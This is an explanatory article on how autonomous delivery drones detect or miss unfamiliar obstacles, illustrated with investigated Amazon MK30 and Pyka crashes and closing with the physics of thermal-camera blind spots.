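# How Autonomous Drones Miss Unfamiliar Obstacles, and How Their Sensing Is Tested

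## How a drone detects obstacles and where detection can fail

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies its route without a pilot at the controls. Such drones deliver parcels, inspect structures and help search for missing people, and much of this work is done at low altitude among buildings, trees and cables. To avoid collisions, software plans a route before take-off around the obstacles on a stored map. During the flight, sensors and more software have to detect any obstacles missing from the map.

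### From the stored map to the motors

Amazon's delivery service, Prime Air, relies heavily on the planning layer. Amazon writes that before a flight of its MK30 drone, a planning system builds a detailed model of the area and draws flight paths around known buildings, bridges and power lines. The drones fly between 115 and 400 feet (35 to 122 m), a range Amazon chose partly to keep them above ground obstacles. But a stored model goes out of date. In October 2025, two drones hit a crane in Arizona that had gone up after the morning rooftop scan, near a route planned at about 200 feet, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent copy of the US accident investigators' record.

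*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second layer works, from sensor to motor, on a drone that won a competition in Bavaria for low flight without satellite navigation. Its main obstacle sensor is a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the light that comes back. The onboard computer uses these measurements to build an occupancy map, a 3D grid that marks space as free, occupied or unknown. The map covers a 60 by 60 m square centred on the drone and is updated ten times a second. A path planner searches the map for a route that avoids occupied cells, another program smooths the route into a curve the drone can fly, and a controller turns the curve into motor commands. Each step limits the ones after it. The map reached only about 30 m ahead of the drone, and Werner and colleagues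 say its small size limited their speed.

*OA-MPPI* (2026), a planner for flight among obstacles that block the view, uses laser rays to fill in its grid. Each ray raises the odds that the cell where it ends is occupied and marks the cells it crossed as free. A cell stays unknown until the rays show whether it is occupied or free. The planner stores the odds as a logarithm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the cell is occupied, so it can combine evidence from successive frames by addition.

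When a clean window pane stands in front of a wall, a ray that passes through the glass and returns from the wall marks the pane's cells as free, and each further frame reinforces the error. If the cells were marked unknown instead, the planner might treat them more cautiously.

Many drones lack some of these parts. Instead of a lidar, small drones often carry a stereo pair, two cameras mounted side by side, with software that calculates distance from the shift between their images. The useful range is short, typically 3 to 6 m for small pairs according to *Time-Optimized Safe Navigation in Unstructured Environments through Learning Based Depth Completion* (2025). Other designs avoid the delay of building a map by doing without one. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) lists drones that match the current depth image against a library of ready-made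 manoeuvres, and others that use a neural network to turn images directly into control commands. With the neural-network designs, engineers have no grid in which to check afterwards whether the obstacle registered.

### Measuring that something is there, and naming it

The geometric approach uses an occupancy map, which marks cells of space as filled without identifying the object that fills them. The planner steers around filled cells whether they contain a chimney or a modern sculpture.

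A trained detector is a neural network that has learned from labelled pictures to find objects in new ones. For each object it finds, it outputs a box, a class name and a confidence score. The drone of Werner and colleagues used a detector only to spot the red flags that marked its waypoints, not to avoid trees. Other designs do use the detector to avoid collisions. An earlier Amazon delivery drone, presented in 2019, used stereo vision for static objects such as a chimney and machine learning for moving ones such as a paraglider or a helicopter. One good reason for this split is that a camera can record an aircraft far beyond the few metres at which a small stereo pair can measure its distance.

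Someone has to choose the minimum score that counts as a detection, and anything that scores lower is dropped from the output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a detector to find runways in pictures from a landing aircraft and set its threshold at 0.695 to balance false boxes against missed runways. A detector is also limited to the classes it was trained on, and a low-flying drone will eventually meet an object outside them. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, point out that most such networks learn under a closed-world assumption, which means that every input is assumed to belong to a known category.

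Software that estimates distance from a single camera learns to do so from large collections of images. A drone with one camera may therefore depend on training data to measure distance as well as to name objects.

The training distribution is the range of scenes and objects in the data a model learned from, and out-of-distribution (OOD) input is sensor data unlike anything in that range. A covariate shift occurs when fog or a new camera changes how familiar things look, and a semantic shift occurs when the scene contains a kind of object that was missing from the training data. Dario and colleagues stress that a model can still be right about OOD input, and that it can also make mistakes on familiar input.

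The operating domain is the set of places, weather, light, speeds and obstacles for which engineers design the drone. They define it on paper, and the training data may not match it. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic runway pictures from a public dataset against the landing positions and angles in their own operating domain. Only 7,868, about 64%, fell inside it, and the team dropped the rest before training. The opposite mismatch is more worrying for a drone, because the operating domain then includes conditions that the training data never covered.

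A runtime monitor is software that checks during flight whether the perception output is reliable. It has no correct answer to compare the output with, so it may instead check whether the drone is still inside its operating domain, whether the image resembles the training data, or whether the network's internal values look as they usually do when its output is correct. When perception fails or the monitor raises an alarm, the drone switches to its fallback behaviour, which is to slow, hover, retreat or land.

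The MK30 has features similar to both. Amazon describes a separate computer that monitors the main flight control software and, if it finds an anomaly, switches to a backup controller and sends the drone home. Amazon does not say that this computer also monitors the cameras. The drone can also perform a Safe Contingent Landing, in which it ends its mission early and scans for a clear spot. The published triggers for this landing include sudden wind, a cell tower outage and multiple failures in redundant systems, but not uncertainty in the drone's perception.

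### Three failures on one flight

When a drone hits something that its sensing should have helped it avoid, one of three failures has occurred. In a sensor miss, the object leaves no usable signal in the sensor data. In a recognition miss, the signal is in the data, but the software does not treat it as an obstacle. In a response failure, the system detects the obstacle or flags uncertainty, but the drone acts too late or not at all.

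A hypothetical delivery flight includes all three. The drone has a stereo pair that measures distances up to 6 m and a forward colour camera that feeds a trained detector. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 4 m to stop from 5 m/s and 27 m from its cruising speed of 15 m/s, so at cruising speed only the detector has enough range to be useful. Each encounter below is a separate case.

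A drone leaving a courtyard at 5 m/s approaches a frameless sheet of glass. Its stereo software matches details of the garden behind the glass and returns the distance to the garden, so the map shows free space and the drone hits the glass without braking. This example of a sensor miss is hypothetical but realistic. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem because transparent surfaces cause ordinary depth sensors to fail and make maps inaccurate.

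Sensors can also miss obstacles for reasons other than transparency. A thermal camera can miss an object whose heat radiation matches the background, and no sensor can detect what lies outside its field of view. The drone in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) struck an obstacle that its sensors could not detect from that angle of approach. In another run, its right-hand sensor detected part of the same obstacle, and the drone got past.

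Next, the drone flies at 15 m/s toward an advertising balloon shaped like a shoe. The camera records the balloon sharply, but the detector, which was trained on aircraft and ordinary balloons, gives it a score of 0.3. The threshold is 0.5, so the software treats the balloon as background, which is a recognition miss. By the time the stereo pair measures the balloon at 6 m, 0.4 seconds remain. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (Blei, Jourdan and Gählert, 2022), written at the drone maker Wingcopter, also uses oddly shaped hot-air balloons as an example. The drone has to avoid such a balloon whether or not its detector has a class for it, yet the paper's scheme also treats the lowest-scoring predictions as background.

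The drone is flying at 5 m/s again when it approaches a telephone wire over the customer's garden. Its wire-detection software correctly identifies the wire 3 m ahead, and the planner orders a stop. The drone needs 4 m to stop, so it hits the wire at about 3 m/s. This is a response failure because the drone eventually sensed and recognized the wire but began braking too late for its speed.

With a different wire, the fault could have been elsewhere. *UCorr* (2025), which presents a model for finding wires with a single camera, notes that existing drone systems do not detect thin obstacles reliably, partly because a wire has few distinctive features and resembles other structures in the picture. Even thinner threads can leave some sensors with no usable signal. *Skyshield* (2025) compared sensors on a 0.86 mm steel wire and a 0.33 mm kite string. A depth camera and a lidar failed completely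 to detect them. A high-resolution colour camera caught faint traces that background clutter easily hid, while an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, showed the threads clearly. The three labels therefore describe a particular drone's encounter with an object, and it is not safe to assume that every missed wire is a sensor miss.

### Which remedy fits which failure

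Ultrasound is one option for detecting glass, because sound reflects from surfaces that light passes through. *Saranga* (2026) tested ultrasound sensors on a palm-sized drone in an indoor course with walls of transparent film about 0.02 mm thick, laid out so that the drone could not get through without detecting the walls.

A drone can sometimes detect glass indirectly with its existing sensors. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) fits a plane to a pane's visible edges and frame, where depth readings are stable, and marks the whole surface as an obstacle. Hopkins and colleagues instead find reflections on the glass and copy their depth into the empty parts of the depth image. A clean, frameless sheet without a reflection gives neither method the cues it needs.

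Adding another colour camera would not help the drone detect the balloon, because the software already has a good picture of it and ignores it. Training the software on more shapes helps it detect those shapes, and a runtime monitor may flag shapes that are still missing from the training data. Designers can also add a sensor that measures distance at long range and treat any solid return as an obstacle, so the software doesn't need to identify the object. A forest drone in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) combines a trained network that predicts collisions with a separate geometric supervisor that enforces collision-free control.

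The hypothetical drone could avoid the wire by detecting it earlier, braking harder or flying slower. At 4 m/s, it would have stopped in 2.8 m, just short of the wire.

A remedy for one of these failures usually does not work for another. A drone that slows to 4 m/s still hits the glass, only less hard. A monitor that compares pictures with the training data has little to flag there, since a garden behind clean glass looks like a garden. Better recognition does not help with a wire that the software already recognises, unless it also recognises the wire from further away. A monitor that correctly flags the balloon changes nothing if no fallback behaviour is connected to the alarm, or if the alarm comes 0.4 seconds before impact. The recognition miss has then become a response failure. A crash report that records only that "the drone did not detect the obstacle" is therefore of limited use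 to whoever has to fix the drone.

### Ground obstacles and other aircraft

In aviation, "detect and avoid" means sensing other aircraft and keeping clear of them. Definitions differ on whether it also covers obstacles such as cranes and wires. *Frequently Used Terms*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, defines it as a capability to detect "conflicting traffic or other hazards" and respond. The scope set by the standards body ASTM is much narrower. Its *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, as listed by iTeh Standards, covers the avoidance of crewed aircraft, leaves terrain, obstacles and other drones to future work, and sets no requirements for birds. A European document on very low flight, listed by GlobalSpec, includes terrain and both fixed and mobile obstacles. British guidance, as quoted by BSI, names traffic and "terrain and other obstacles"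 as separate functions.

Detecting aircraft differs from detecting obstacles physically as well as legally. The drone company Zipline announced a detect-and-avoid system that uses microphones to listen for aircraft up to 2,000 m away (sUAS News, *Zipline unveils first onboard, acoustic detection & avoidance system for autonomous drones*, 2022). A helicopter is loud, but a wire or an idle crane may make no sound, so a drone that detects aircraft very well by sound could still have no means of detecting wires or idle cranes.

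The obstacles a drone avoids can also change during the flight. Amazon says the MK30 detects trampolines and clotheslines during the delivery descent, and uses its cameras in forward flight to judge whether to evade other aircraft. The drone may also detect ground obstacles in forward flight. Amazon claimed that its earlier design could identify a chimney in its path in transit, and the company's tests of the MK30 included erecting a crane in the flight path. But neither these statements nor the phrase "detect and avoid" on a specification sheet shows which ground obstacles the production drone can avoid at cruising speed, or from what distance.

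## What investigated drone crashes show about missed obstacles

Public accounts of drone crashes usually establish what the drone hit and when. They are much weaker on why its sensing did not prevent the collision. A reader can get further by asking five questions about each crash, in this order:

1. Was the object on the stored map, in the right place and at the right height?
2. Was it in the sensors' view?
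3. Did it leave a usable signal in the sensor data?
4. Did the software recognise it as an obstacle?
5. Did the drone act on it in time?

If the map was right, the fault probably lies in navigation or planning. Otherwise, the drone depended on its sensors. The answers to questions 2 and 3 show whether the sensors missed the obstacle, the answer to question 4 shows whether the drone failed to recognize it, and the answer to question 5 shows whether the drone's response failed.

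The stored map shows only whether the planner had information about the object. To determine whether the drone detected the object and how it responded, an investigator needs the sensors' fields of view, the raw images or laser returns, the detector's output and the log of flight commands. Investigators have mostly published the flight track, which gives the drone's position and height over time.

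In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drone operators and looks into their incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) independently investigates accidents and names a "probable cause", but does not assign blame.

### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The times below come from the NTSB's narratives, as copied by NTSB Reports (for the second drone, in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*).

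| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the job site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:40:10 | The second drone powers up at the delivery centre |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stops at about 200 ft (61 m) above ground, about 150 ft west of the crane |
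| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to descend from about 200 ft |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with the second drone at about 60 ft, about 160 ft east of the crane |

The map almost certainly didn't include the crane. Amazon's crews scan twice a day, in the morning and around midday, about five hours apart. The crane was on site during the morning scan, but nobody had raised it yet. It then stood upright for almost two hours before the first drone arrived. Because such a crane takes only half an hour to put up, scans this far apart cannot reliably detect it.

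The crane was probably in view, since the first drone flew east for its last 55 recorded seconds in daylight and calm air, with 10 miles of visibility. But the NTSB has not published what the cameras covered. The crane also had a 67 ft lattice extension, an open framework that was harder to see than a solid mast because sky showed through it. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 ft and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 ft, so both may have hit the lattice.

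It is still unknown whether the crane produced a usable signal in the drones' sensors, or whether the software recognised it. Investigators recovered both drones and downloaded their flight data. The published narratives include times, heights and headings from that data, but no camera images or list of what the software detected.

The heights give some hints about whether either drone reacted. The first was still at about 200 ft when its data stopped. If the operator's estimate is right, it then dropped 35 to 50 ft before reaching the crane. At the MK30's top cruising speed of 73 mph, it would have covered that remaining distance to the crane in about 1.4 seconds. It may have been diving to pass under the boom. The estimate could also be wrong, since the operator was judging height from the ground or the cab while something unexpected hit his crane.

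The second drone dropped about 145 ft in its last four recorded seconds. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that it is unclear whether the drone lost contact before or after the impact. At 73 mph it could have covered at most about 430 ft in those four seconds, so it began to descend no more than about 270 ft short of the crane. The published figures are consistent with a descent that began that far out or one that began at the crane. The first would suggest that the drone detected the crane but reacted too late, which is a response failure. In the second case, the drone fell because the impact damaged it, and a sensor miss or a recognition miss would be the likelier explanation for the crash.

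### Why the second drone still took off

The second drone was still on the ground when the first one hit the crane. It left the delivery centre 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data stopped, and flew toward the same place at the same planned height. A rule that stops all departures when a drone disappears in flight, until someone finds out why, would have prevented the second collision without better cameras.

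The NTSB does not explain why nobody stopped the second drone. Amazon's staff may not have known they had lost the first one, or they may have treated the loss as a communications fault. Amazon may have had no procedure for stopping the fleet, or one that took longer than seven minutes. Yet Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link helps coordinate drone traffic for Amazon and others, said in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* that a pilot monitors the MK30 in flight.

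The crane operator had stopped work after the first impact and was examining the damage when the second drone struck. The batteries caught fire, but nobody was hurt and the crane had no structural damage. In comments on proposed US drone rules quoted by FLYING, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association later argued that two crashes into one obstacle indicated "a systemic problem". That is a fair reading even without the sensor data, because the second drone's departure was itself an operational failure.

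Amazon paused its flights near Phoenix and planned to resume them on 3 October, two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). After an internal review, Amazon spokesman Terrence Clark told CNN that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". He added that Amazon had begun visually inspecting the landscape more closely for moving obstructions such as cranes.

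This could be true in a narrow sense. If Amazon designed the MK30 to rely on its map and the rooftop scans for cranes at cruising height, then the drones worked as designed, but the design left a gap of several hours. If Amazon expected the drones to see a crane and avoid it, some part of the technology failed. Amazon's remedy suggests the first explanation, since more inspections improve the map but don't change the drone's sensing. Outsiders would need the internal review to be sure.

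NTSB Reports lists both collisions with the status "Factual report" and no probable cause. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, the NTSB put the case in Class 3, a class of investigation meant to identify the safety issues underlying an accident. The missing fleet-wide stop seems to be one of those issues.

### Cables struck on the way up

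Two other MK30s hit cables while climbing away from a delivery. The first collision was in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, the month Amazon began commercial service there. One of the drone's six propellers caught in an overhead internet cable, the motors shut down and the drone came down under control, according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*, which relied on video obtained by CNBC. Amazon called this a Safe Contingent Landing and said it "was not a crash."

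The landing feature limited the damage, but it started after the cable had caught the propeller, so it is not evidence that the drone detected the cable. Amazon itself reported the event to the FAA, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*, and the FAA opened an investigation. The NTSB decided that the event did not meet its threshold for an investigation.

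The second case, in Huntington Woods near Detroit on 20 November 2026, ended worse. An MK30 had just dropped a bottle of shampoo in a back garden when it struck a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. It wobbled out of control, hit a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt. The customer, Jim Brennan, told WXYZ in an account carried by CNN that he had watched the drone leave and realised it was underneath a wire and about to rise into it.

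Brennan's account raises the question of whether the drone's sensors can see what is above it. The FAA technical report *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) describes a delivery as a descent, the release of the package from about 13 ft, and a vertical climb. Cameras that look down to check a garden for people and clotheslines may have a poor view of what is overhead. Amazon has described cameras on the MK30, but the sources on these two crashes do not establish whether any camera covers the space directly above the drone. Anyone assessing a delivery drone should ask what its cameras cover during the descent and, separately, during the climb.

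In both cases the drone had come down without hitting the cable, so a climb along exactly the same line should have cleared it too. The drone may have drifted or repositioned itself while it was low, or wind may have moved the cable. A flight track accurate to less than a metre would help to separate these explanations, as would a record of whether the drone detected the cable during its descent. If it did but then failed to keep the cable on its occupancy map for the climb, better cameras would not fix the problem.

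It is also unclear whether the cables were too thin to detect. Reporters describe both as thin but do not give a diameter, and the laboratory results for steel wire and kite string less than a millimetre thick may not apply to a cable serving a house. Healander told WXYZ that some places are not mapped well enough and that the remedy was "probably more detection on the aircraft itself". He was commenting as an industry figure, not reporting a finding from the investigation.

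The FAA is investigating the Huntington Woods crash. Its preliminary report lists the cable, the garage and the power lines but does not give a cause, according to Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026). Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports that the NTSB was still gathering information and had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes both agencies as investigating.

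### Obstacles that belonged on the map

In February 2026, an Amazon drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. The FAA was still investigating in November, according to Arab 48's *السلطات الأميركية تحقق في سقوط مسيّرة توصيل تابعة لـ"أمازون" فوق منزل* (2026). The article gives too little detail to attribute the crash to any of the three failures. Unlike a crane that appears between two scans, an apartment building would normally be on the map, so investigators have to consider whether the drone was off its route or its position estimate was wrong, as well as whether its sensors missed the wall.

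A crash in West Virginia a month later shows that a drone can still hit an obstacle that is on the map. On 17 March 2026, a Pelican Cargo, a fixed-wing cargo drone made by Pyka, clipped a tree while landing itself during a test at Summit Point. It then hit a power line and broke up on the ground. NTSB Reports' *March 17, 2026 · Pyka Pelican Cargo · N136ZP* (2026) includes a probable cause, so this is one of the few cases here with an official explanation of why the drone hit something.

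Before the flight, Pyka's staff measured the nearby trees as rising about 46 ft above the runway. The planning software treated this as their height above the ground they stood on, which was lower than the runway, so it placed the treetops too low. The staff had also overlooked one tree that was about 15 ft taller than the others. The NTSB gave the inaccurate obstacle height as the probable cause.

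The crew had the drone make several passes to check its approach and posted two observers along the route, one of them level with the tallest obstacle. But the drone had no lidar or similar obstacle sensor, so nothing on board could correct the map. The NTSB wrote that such equipment could have detected the tree and aborted the landing. That is plausible because a tree is a large, solid target for a laser, but nobody tested such a sensor on that approach.

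### The test-range crashes at Pendleton

Drones can also crash because they react to something that is not there, as two did at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 returning to its landing pad switched off its propellers 217 ft above the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 ft. Both fell and were destroyed.

These details come from a Bloomberg report on NTSB documents, republished as SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*. According to the documents, faulty lidar readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed. A software change had made the lidar more sensitive, as DroneDJ (2025) also reported. The NTSB's probable cause finding, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, supports the core of this account. It attributes the loss of engine power in flight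 to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

Sources disagree about whether rain was involved. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their sensors more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The false altitude is therefore much better established than what triggered it. Amazon separately said that dust could, in rare cases, interfere with an altitude sensor on the MK30, and that it had found this problem in Arizona and fixed it before it caused an accident.

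The drones registered the ground as directly beneath them when it was about 200 ft below, and the software immediately acted on the false reading. This doesn't quite fit any of the three failures from the previous section, because the drones did not miss an obstacle. Amazon's previous model had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in on landing. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that model accepted a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed, so the lidar alone could not have shut down the propellers. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30.

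Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume the old switches would have prevented the crashes. However, the two-out-of-three design does seem to address exactly this fault. Amazon also said it now combined several sensor inputs so that a single wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. This fix appears to restore the same protection by other means. The FAA approved Amazon's changes in March 2025.

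The four-minute interval also matters for Tolleson because, ten months before the crane collisions, Amazon had lost two drones within minutes to what appears to have been a shared fault. Drones of one model run the same software and often fly the same route, so whatever brings down one may well bring down the next. Operators can learn that on a test range with little harm. It would be useful to know whether Amazon introduced a rule after December 2024 for grounding the fleet when a drone crashes, and if so, why the second drone at Tolleson still departed.

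A later Pendleton test, on 21 February 2025, involved real obstacles. Amazon staff were testing the Safe Contingent Landing and had placed a cart in the delivery area. While an MK30 hovered above it, an employee flew another drone overhead. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. The MK30 came to rest on the ground, then unexpectedly climbed again, began to oscillate and crashed.

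The MK30 avoided one obstacle, as the last of the five questions requires, but ran into another in doing so. It would have passed a test with only the other drone overhead, and might have passed one with only the cart. The published report does not establish whether the MK30 had detected the cart. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the drone's "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle", which only restates that it collided. An engineer could not work out from this whether to change the sensors, the detector or the rule for choosing an escape route.

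### Amazon's claims for its perception system

Amazon made its boldest claims in 2019, about an earlier drone. It said that wires were among the hardest things to detect in low flight, and that its drones could recognise and avoid them while descending into a customer's garden and climbing out again. It also called the drone "independently safe" and said it would not fly into an object that had not been there before, even if its mission directed it to.

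Amazon claims a "best-in-class perception system" for the MK30, but its more specific statements are narrower. Its promise about clotheslines and trampolines applies to the delivery descent, and a later British page from Amazon has the same limit. Neither passage repeats the 2019 claim about wires during the climb, which is when the drones in Waco and Huntington Woods hit cables. The omission may just be loose marketing copy, or it may reflect a real difference between the two designs, and a buyer or regulator should ask which.

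The collisions count against some of these claims more than others. The claim that a drone *can* detect wires is weak, because it holds even for a drone that detects 95 wires out of 100 and hits the other five. The claim that a drone *will refuse* to fly into a new object allows no exceptions, so the collisions at Tolleson, where two drones flew into a crane that workers had raised after the morning scan, count more heavily against it.

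Amazon's 2019 promise was about a different aircraft, but the FAA-hosted noise report also describes the MK30 as "independently safe." That report dates from September 2025, the month before the crane collisions.

Amazon had already tested the MK30 against a crane, which makes the Tolleson crash harder to explain. But Amazon's account of the tests does not give the number of approaches, their speed and height, the type of crane or how often the drone avoided it. Avoiding a solid boom while moving slowly in a hover is much easier than avoiding an open lattice at 73 mph. The test therefore shows that Amazon knew about the hazard, but not that the drone could handle the crane at Tolleson.

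### Why the crashes give no miss rate

The table shows the answers to the five questions for each collision with an obstacle. A question mark means that the answer is unclear from the published accounts.

| Collision | On the map? | In view? | In the data? | Recognised? | Acted on in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolleson, crane | Almost certainly not | Probably | ? | ? | No, and possibly no reaction at all |
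| Waco, cable | ? | ? | ? | ? | No, the drone landed after impact |
| Huntington Woods, cable | ? | ? | ? | ? | No |
| Richardson, building | Probably | ? | ? | ? | No |
| Summit Point, tree | Too low or missing | No obstacle sensor | No | No | No |
| Pendleton, cart | ? | ? | ? | ? | No, the drone was avoiding another drone |

The middle of the table, which would distinguish a sensor miss from a recognition miss, is nearly empty. Only the Summit Point case has a clear answer there, because the drone had no sensor to examine. For the MK30, releasing a few seconds of camera images and detector output from each flight would do more to identify the type of miss than another year of news reports.

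Data from more crashes would not be enough to calculate a miss rate either, because a miss rate is the number of obstacles a drone fails to detect divided by the number it encounters, and nobody outside Amazon knows the second number. Amazon told CNN that it flew nearly 6,000 deliveries a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026, but most of those flights may have encountered no obstacles missing from the map.

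Suppose a fleet makes 300,000 flights in a year and hits two unmapped obstacles. If one flight in 1,000 meets such an obstacle, the drones met 300 and missed 0.7% of them. If only one flight in 100,000 does, they met three and missed two. The crash rate per flight is the same in both cases, but the drones' obstacle sensing is fairly good in the first and poor in the second. An operator may cite a low crash rate as proof of good perception when the rate mostly reflects how rarely its drones meet unmapped obstacles.

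The count of known collisions is also incomplete. Operators must report an incident to the FAA if it involves serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, not counting the drone, the agency told WXYZ. A drone that clips a branch and flies home damaged can fall below that threshold, as can one that brakes a metre from a wall, although engineers would find reports of such near misses especially useful. The FAA also has a form for minor unexpected events in normal drone operations, the UAS Flight Anomaly Report, and counts from such forms would be closer to the data needed to calculate a miss rate.

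The count also depends on how incidents are classified. Tolleson has two NTSB case numbers, while the NTSB classed Waco as a "non-action event" and Amazon denied that it was a crash. A count of NTSB investigations alone would omit Waco, even though it closely resembles the later crash in Huntington Woods. Publicity depends on witnesses. People filmed the collisions in both Waco and Huntington Woods, but they are much less likely to film a survey drone hitting a cable in a forest. Amazon is prominent in these cases partly because it makes so many flights over people's homes, so its prominence doesn't show that its drones are worse than others.

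No investigator or news report cited here attributes a crash to a material that is invisible to a thermal camera. This is weak evidence that such crashes do not happen, because Amazon's descriptions of the MK30 do not identify any of its cameras as thermal, and the drones in these collisions may not have had thermal cameras. Even if a drone did have one, investigators would need its thermal images from the flight to tell whether an object blended into its background or the software ignored it. For now, the evidence for thermal blind spots comes from physics and laboratory measurements.

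## Working out what a thermal camera cannot see

A thermal camera forms its picture from heat radiation, which every object gives off, so it works in complete darkness. Most small models respond to wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, a band called long-wave infrared. Radiation passes through the lens and slightly warms a grid of tiny elements, and the camera turns each element's warming into the brightness of one pixel. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues note in *The Heat is On* (2026) that drones from DJI, Skydio and Teledyne use such cameras to navigate and avoid obstacles in poor visibility.

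A thermal camera's picture shows only differences in radiation. If an obstacle sends the camera as much radiation as the background behind it, both appear the same shade of grey and the obstacle can't be seen. An engineer can often predict this kind of sensor miss by calculation before the drone flies.

### Emitted and reflected radiation

An opaque surface sends the camera two kinds of radiation: its own, and a reflection of its surroundings. Emissivity is the heat radiation a surface emits as a fraction, from 0 to 1, of what a perfect emitter (a "blackbody") at the same temperature would emit. Brick, leaves and matt paint come close to 1, while polished metal can be 0.1 or lower. An opaque surface reflects whatever share it does not emit, so the radiance *L* that leaves it toward the camera is

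*L* = *ε* · *B*(*T*) + (1 − *ε*) · *R*

where *ε* is the emissivity, *B*(*T*) is the radiance of a blackbody at the surface's temperature *T*, and *R* is the radiance of whatever the surface reflects.

A thermal camera cannot separate the radiation an object emits from the radiation it reflects. It converts the sum of the two into an apparent temperature, which can differ from the object's real one. *Review of Cutting Temperature Measurement Methods* explains that a glossy object looks colder in cold surroundings and hotter in hot ones because the camera receives more reflected radiation than emitted radiation.

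For temperatures close together, a simpler version of the formula is accurate enough. Call the background's apparent temperature *T*₀ and that of the reflected surroundings *S*. Near *T*₀, blackbody radiance rises almost in a straight line with temperature, by the same amount for each degree. Subtracting the background's radiance and dividing by that amount gives the contrast in degrees:

contrast ≈ *ε* · (*T* − *T*₀) + (1 − *ε*) · (*S* − *T*₀)

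A metal housing can be 18 °C warmer than the background and still be invisible to a thermal camera. This happens if the housing has an emissivity of 0.1 and reflects surroundings 2 °C colder than the background. Its own warmth adds 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 °C to its apparent temperature, and the reflection subtracts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 °C, which leaves no contrast with the background.

The straight-line formula is an approximation. With a background at 15 °C, the full radiation law gives a leftover contrast of about 0.2 °C, and the exact match comes when the housing is about 16 °C warmer instead of 18. The formula is therefore useful for finding dangerous combinations, but not for proving that a particular one is safe. The match is also lost if the reflected surroundings cool by another 5 °C, because the housing then looks 4.5 °C colder than the background and stands out clearly.

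### Polished metal, covers and the sky

Outdoors, a shiny surface often reflects the sky, whose apparent temperature varies widely with the weather. *Environmentally Dependent Countermeasures to Passive Infrared Detection* (Peck and Lacombe, 1998) reports winter conditions recorded at a US Army test site. On a clear morning, the air was at −17 °C, the snow surface at −22 °C and the sky at an apparent −45 °C. At dusk in light snowfall, the air was at −9 °C, the snow at −12 °C and the sky at −15 °C. On an overcast day with melting snow, everything was close to 0 °C.

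The table applies the simple formula to a hypothetical polished panel with an emissivity of 0.1, at air temperature, in those conditions.

| Conditions | Panel reflects | Background | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear morning | Sky | Snow | About −20 °C |
| Clear morning | Snow | Snow | About +0.5 °C |
| Clear morning | Sky | Sky | About +3 °C |
| Dusk, light snowfall | Sky | Snow | About −2.4 °C |
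| Overcast thaw | Sky | Snow | About 0 °C |

On the clear morning, the same panel goes from obvious to nearly invisible when it tilts from the sky toward the snow. A drone flying around it may detect it and lose it within seconds. It is therefore wrong to call a material "thermally invisible" without stating the background, viewing angle and time of day. A supplier's claim that a camera "detects metal structures" is incomplete without the same details.

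A reflective cover behaves like the panel, whatever is underneath it. Peck and Lacombe found that such a cover blended into the ground when the sky and the snow had similar temperatures, and would show up as a distinct blob when the sky was much colder or warmer. A drone is more likely to encounter this effect with foil-faced insulation on a building site or metal cladding on a roof.

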